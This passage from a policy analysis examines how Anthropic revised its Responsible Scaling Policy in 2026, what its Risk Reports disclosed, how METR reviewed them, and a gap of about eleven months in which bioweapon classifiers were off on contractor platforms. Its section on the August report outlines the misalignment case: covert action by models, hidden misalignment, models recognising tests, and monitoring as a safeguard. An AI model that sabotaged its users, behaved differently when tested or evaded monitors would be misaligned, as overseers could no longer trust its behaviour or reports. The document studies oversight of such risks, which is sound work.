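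Williams and Freund compared three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause later, or drop it openly and add other forms of accountability. They preferred the last, partly because the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much risk it was adding. They remained concerned that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

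Critics argued that the RSP was not a commitment if Anthropic could rewrite it. Many had understood the policy as binding Anthropic in advance to stop at a threshold, even if stopping would hurt the company. Some said that Anthropic employees had described it to them this way, and that people had chosen careers partly because of it. These critics thought the escape clause hardly mattered, because Anthropic could always issue a new version. They also used the argument about incentives against Anthropic, saying that if it could not trust itself to report a dangerous ability when the result might force a pause, its experiment in self-governance had failed.

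Anthropic staff replied that they had always regarded the first policy as a draft to improve, and that a new form of risk management was bound to change fundamentally. They had hoped voluntary policies would lead to regulation that bound every developer. Since that had not happened, they thought a policy based on disclosure was more realistic than a pause by one company. One employee asked for specific examples of people who had relied on the old promise.

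These replies do more to explain why Anthropic changed the policy than how it had described the policy before. GovAI agreed with Anthropic about the underlying problem but found that the company had given the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, was harsher. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. If she is right, the rewrite at least made the published policy a more accurate guide to what the company would do.

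Anthropic was fairly open about the rewrite. It stated in the new policy's introduction that it could no longer commit to the stronger measures on its own. The dated note was less informative. It described the new reports and roadmap but did not mention the pause, and it linked to a separate post for the reasoning. Anthropic also did not provide a marked-up comparison with version 2.2, as it has for most smaller updates. GovAI found no explanation of why the policy no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons or refers to cyber operations. The preamble calls for reasons, so the missing explanation was a lapse in transparency.

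The effect on commitment IV was more serious. Anthropic can still choose to stop at a threshold, but it has promised to do so only in limited circumstances.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times in the next five months:

- **3.1 (2 April 2026):** It clarified the threshold for automated AI research and stated that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it.
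- **3.2 (29 April):** It allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, and required regular briefings for the trust.
- **3.3 (26 May):** It revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern" and refined the rules for updates on individual models.
- **3.4 (8 July):** It revised the research threshold again, changed who inside the company sees unredacted Risk Reports, and adjusted the rules on the reports' coverage, redactions and outside review.

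The notes vary in how much they explain. On the web page, Anthropic described the two main changes in version 3.1 as clarifications that did not significantly change the policy's substance, but in the changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the research threshold. The note on version 3.3 doesn't make clear whether the weapons threshold became stricter or looser, so readers have to compare the policies. Version 3.0 set the threshold at weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, while the current text covers weapons with comparable consequences, so Anthropic became more cautious on that point.

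The research threshold concerns the rate at which AI improves, which may not double even if researchers become twice as productive. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power and better algorithms together produce a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would mean two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold gain. In version 3.4, Anthropic added that the threshold would not apply if AI was only offsetting a slowdown from other causes, because progress might then continue at the same pace. It explained this reasoning in full and admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". But the change also means that AI could speed up research dramatically without triggering the threshold.

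In November, Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold, basing the decision on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found this in an amended share prospectus of 10 November. A day earlier, in the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that the model itself did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, but a reader who saw only the system card would have missed the more important one.

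Anthropic reports more clearly on its safety roadmap. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording and target date of each finished or substantially changed goal beside an account of what happened, which makes it harder to replace a goal without readers noticing. One goal was to build an internal system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to report flaws. Anthropic recorded that it completed this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

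### Reports of noncompliance

On 24 March 2026, Anthropic published a revised policy on how staff can report possible breaches of the RSP, which it had introduced internally the month before. The revision added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. Under the RSP, at least one executive who receives reports must not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic must also investigate promptly, protect whoever made the report from retaliation and update the board every quarter.

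If an investigation confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must notify the board but only "may" issue a public notice. The October 2024 review is the only entry on the RSP page up to 26 May 2026 in which Anthropic admitted breaking its rules. Because Anthropic has no duty to publish confirmed breaches, outsiders cannot tell whether there were no others or whether Anthropic dealt with them privately. Commitment VII, read with the promise of adherence in VI, calls for more public disclosure than this.

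### The November 2026 delay

Anthropic eventually slowed down, though the RSP does not appear to have required it to. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks. It had also paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment and could extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

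Anthropic accepted a delay that Amodei called "very substantial" without waiting for its competitors to do the same. This counts against the view that Anthropic would never slow down without a binding promise, and it also complicates the case for version 3.0. However, Anthropic chose when to stop and will decide when to resume, whereas the old policy at least tied a pause to a stated condition.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but proposed a law to limit how fast developers can use AI to improve AI. After the February rewrite, GovAI had argued that Anthropic's own reasoning required it to push harder for this kind of regulation.

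## The 2026 Risk Reports and their outside reviews

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and offered more disclosure in return, mostly through the new Risk Reports. Unlike a system card, which describes one release, a Risk Report covers Anthropic's models together. In it, Anthropic compares their abilities with its safeguards and argues for an overall level of risk. It must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The Risk Reports come closer than any other Anthropic document to fulfilling commitment VII, because they present assessments, thresholds, safeguards and decisions in one place.

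### The sabotage reports and the first Risk Report

Anthropic first tried the format in a pilot report on a single risk, that a model might sabotage the people relying on it (Anthropic, 2025). The report assessed this risk as of summer 2025. Anthropic showed METR and its own Stress-Testing Team all the text it had withheld from the public, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate.

The Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. METR (2026) reviewed unredacted copies of the 11 February version and of a revision that Anthropic shared on 3 March. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* found the evidence generally clear but called for more analysis in places. In April, Anthropic published a similar report on Claude Mythos Preview, which it called its best-aligned model so far, though one that sometimes took concerning actions.

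The first full Risk Report also dates from February. METR reviewed its section on automated research and later updated the review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the material the group had seen beyond the public report: five omitted passages, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public text afterwards.

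### What the RSP requires

Under version 3.4 of the RSP, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report has a coverage date, at most 30 days before publication, and covers every model available to the public on that date. The report covers an internal model only if Anthropic has decided that the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those in an earlier report. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically meets this condition.

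The old policy required Anthropic to publish a summary only for models it deployed. The new policy narrows that gap by giving the company 30 days to publish an analysis if it concludes that an internal model is significantly riskier than anything it has publicly analysed. The 30 days start when Anthropic reaches that conclusion, so a slow internal decision delays the disclosure.

For each threat, Anthropic must present its test results, describe its safeguards and judge how much risk remains with them in place. It must also disclose any departures from the safeguards described in its previous report and any goals it missed on its safety roadmap.

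The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive it afterwards. The board and the trust must both approve if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger other developers already create.

In the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, Anthropic explained its redactions in words very close to the exceptions in commitment VII. The current RSP lists more grounds for redaction and leaves out the balancing test.

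| Ground for withholding | Commitment VII | Opus 4.6 sabotage report | RSP 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Publishing would increase risk | Publishing would directly increase the risk of misuse | Someone could exploit the information to cause harm |
| Commercial sensitivity | Only if the disclosure is disproportionate to the benefit to society | Only if the public benefit does not justify it | Proprietary information, with no balancing test |
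| Other grounds | None | None given | Legal duties, privacy and an open-ended "not limited to" |

In other ways the RSP is stricter than the Seoul pledge. Anthropic promises to keep redactions to a minimum, disclose that each one exists and try to give a brief reason for it. A full external review also brings back the balancing test, because the reviewer must judge whether the redactions strike a fair balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's.

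Such a review is required only if the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and the redactions are so heavy that an outsider could not meaningfully assess the conclusions. Anthropic's executives, board or trustees decide whether the redactions are that heavy, although at least 200 employees see the full text and could object. The trust can also request a public or private review, but had not done so as of the August report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

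In a full review, Anthropic redacts only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, and asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company. They must protect confidential details but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

Anthropic found in November that it had met the research threshold, but that doesn't settle whether its next report, due by mid-February 2027, needs this review. The rule concerns a *model* that crosses the threshold, but Anthropic based its finding on its overall pace and on future models.

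### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. It is 186 pages long and has a coverage date of 15 July. The introduction includes notes on changes to the redaction rules and on unreleased models. The sections that follow cover misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

It rated all of these risks as low, but two of the four ratings had worsened since February, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the report for security specialists. Misalignment went from "very low" to "low", and Anthropic also became more pessimistic about known chemical and biological weapons. It kept automated research at "low" but with less confidence, partly because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests, so those tests could no longer measure further gains.

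The section on misalignment shows what a Risk Report adds to a list of test scores. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the argument as eight claims, which readers can challenge one at a time. In outline, the case is as follows:

- The models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly.
- Harm from the misalignment Anthropic already knows about should be low.
- Severe hidden misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. Anthropic bases this on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained the current models and its tests of their behaviour.
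- Severe misalignment that appears only in certain situations is harder to exclude, but the expected harm is low.
- Monitoring, restricted computing environments and code review would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known or situational misalignment.
- Those safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe if a model turns out to have the pervasive, hidden kind.

The remaining claims are that Anthropic has considered the right threats and that the risk of someone deliberately engineering a misaligned model is low.

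The assessment therefore depends heavily on the claim that pervasive hidden misalignment is very unlikely, because Anthropic has less confidence in its safeguards if that claim is wrong. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence for the claim. Anthropic also included Claude's review of the assessment, which may catch errors in the reasoning but is not an independent opinion on whether Claude can be trusted.

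The analysis centres on Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased system that the public might never have heard of under the old policy. Anthropic said that staff used both heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that Model 2 was noticeably better at many internal tasks. The improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions that it trains without intending to release them.

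Anthropic was also fairly open about its research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into the company's production systems. Anthropic believed AI was significantly speeding up its research, but did not believe it had doubled the pace.

### Eleven months without classifiers

The most serious disclosure in the August report is that the classifiers meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. This gap lasted from the classifiers' introduction in May 2025 until April 2026.

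According to figures from the report cited in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), about 50,000 people had this access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic traced the problem to a setting meant for internal use. The setting turned off both blocking and logging, so the traffic never reached the staff and systems that look for misuse. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors' checks were too weak for the purpose.

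After learning of the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed during those months for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from attempts to test the models' safety. Benzinga reported that the company had fixed the problem and found no misuse, but worried that similar gaps might exist elsewhere. The search is good evidence against widespread abuse but weaker evidence against misuse by one careful person, who would have tried to make dangerous questions look ordinary.

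Anthropic then downgraded the verdict it had given in its February report. When it published that verdict, the classifiers had been off on these platforms for about nine months, and it had not noticed. The February report was therefore wrong about how well Anthropic was carrying out its own safeguards, which is the main thing a company is asked to report under commitment VII. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was hiding the gap. But a company can't report a fault it doesn't know about, and this one had also removed the records that might have revealed it.

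An outside review probably would not have helped. METR's review of the February report covered automated research, and even a reviewer of the weapons section would have been reading a description written by people who did not know about the problem. To find the problem, someone would have had to check whether the classifiers were running.

The public also learned of the gap about four months after it closed. Anthropic updated its RSP page on 26 May without mentioning the gap. The delay was allowed because the RSP lets Anthropic wait until the next Risk Report to disclose such deviations, and commitment VII sets no deadline. Still, during those months, people outside the company had a February verdict that was no longer correct.

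Mowshowitz had been sceptical of Risk Reports but changed his mind after reading this one. He gave Anthropic credit for revealing alarming things that it did not have to disclose, on the assumption that "they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Readers of the public version cannot test that assumption. No law is known to have forced this admission, but Anthropic's own policy did call for it, which is a point in favour of a rule that makes a company revisit its last report.

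### METR's reviews of the August report

METR reviewed two sections of the August report, on quite different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither. After hearing from the company, the reviewers changed wording and some methodology but none of their conclusions.

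Anthropic's veto matters even if Anthropic does not use it, because reviewers know about it while they write. It also conflicts with the RSP's description of a full external review, in which confidentiality is the only limit on what reviewers may publish. This review was therefore less independent than the one Anthropic says it is working towards.

METR's review of the section on automated research, published on 5 November, was much more thorough. METR had the private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. Anthropic had no veto this time, but it could redact non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the review's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

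In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These judgments are consistent, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger is high. The second, however, casts doubt on Anthropic's August account, in which research was faster but had not doubled in speed.

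The evidence is in a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had access to training data and computing figures, benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's estimate of a near-doubling used March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. The true figure could be as low as a factor of about 1.3. METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than METR's review and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

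Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers go faster. In Anthropic's view, faster rivals mean more risk, so this is a safety argument. But a company would also want to keep such details secret for commercial reasons, which makes commitment VII's two exceptions, for increased risk and for sensitive commercial information, hard to separate here. METR added that much of the redacted evidence could support several interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to put it together. Publishing it might therefore not settle the disagreement, but without it outsiders can't form their own view.

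METR was able to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is better than an ordinary redaction because readers at least know that the public case is incomplete and in which areas.

Five days after the review, Anthropic said in its amended share prospectus that it had met the research threshold. This moved the company closer to METR's position, but Anthropic did not concede the point about the July models.

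### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that a METR team was receiving access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff now have company equipment, desks and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic has no veto over their conclusions. However, the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

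Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with others, including the AI company Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, cautioned that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

The programme's reasoning closely follows the second sentence of commitment VII, which says companies should share with trusted actors what they cannot publish. Anthropic explained that some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, and that evaluators would study this information and publish their evidence and conclusions. Publishing their findings goes further than the Seoul wording, which asks only that trusted actors receive the information. The programme also addresses the weakness that the classifier gap exposed, because people working inside a company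 can check whether a safeguard is running. It is unclear whether these evaluators will spend their time on such checks.

Their independence is less certain. Anthropic wrote in October that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. Yet it pays Accenture, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic has acknowledged the problem, and *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the company's view that pooled or government funding would be better. There are also no agreed standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, so Anthropic negotiates those terms with its own evaluators.

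The Seoul signatories left the term "trusted actor" open, so a non-profit or a consultancy can count as one, but the only examples they gave were governmental. Mowshowitz accepted Anthropic's redactions to METR's study as necessary to get a report at all, but thought Congress should see the full version. He backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic for it.
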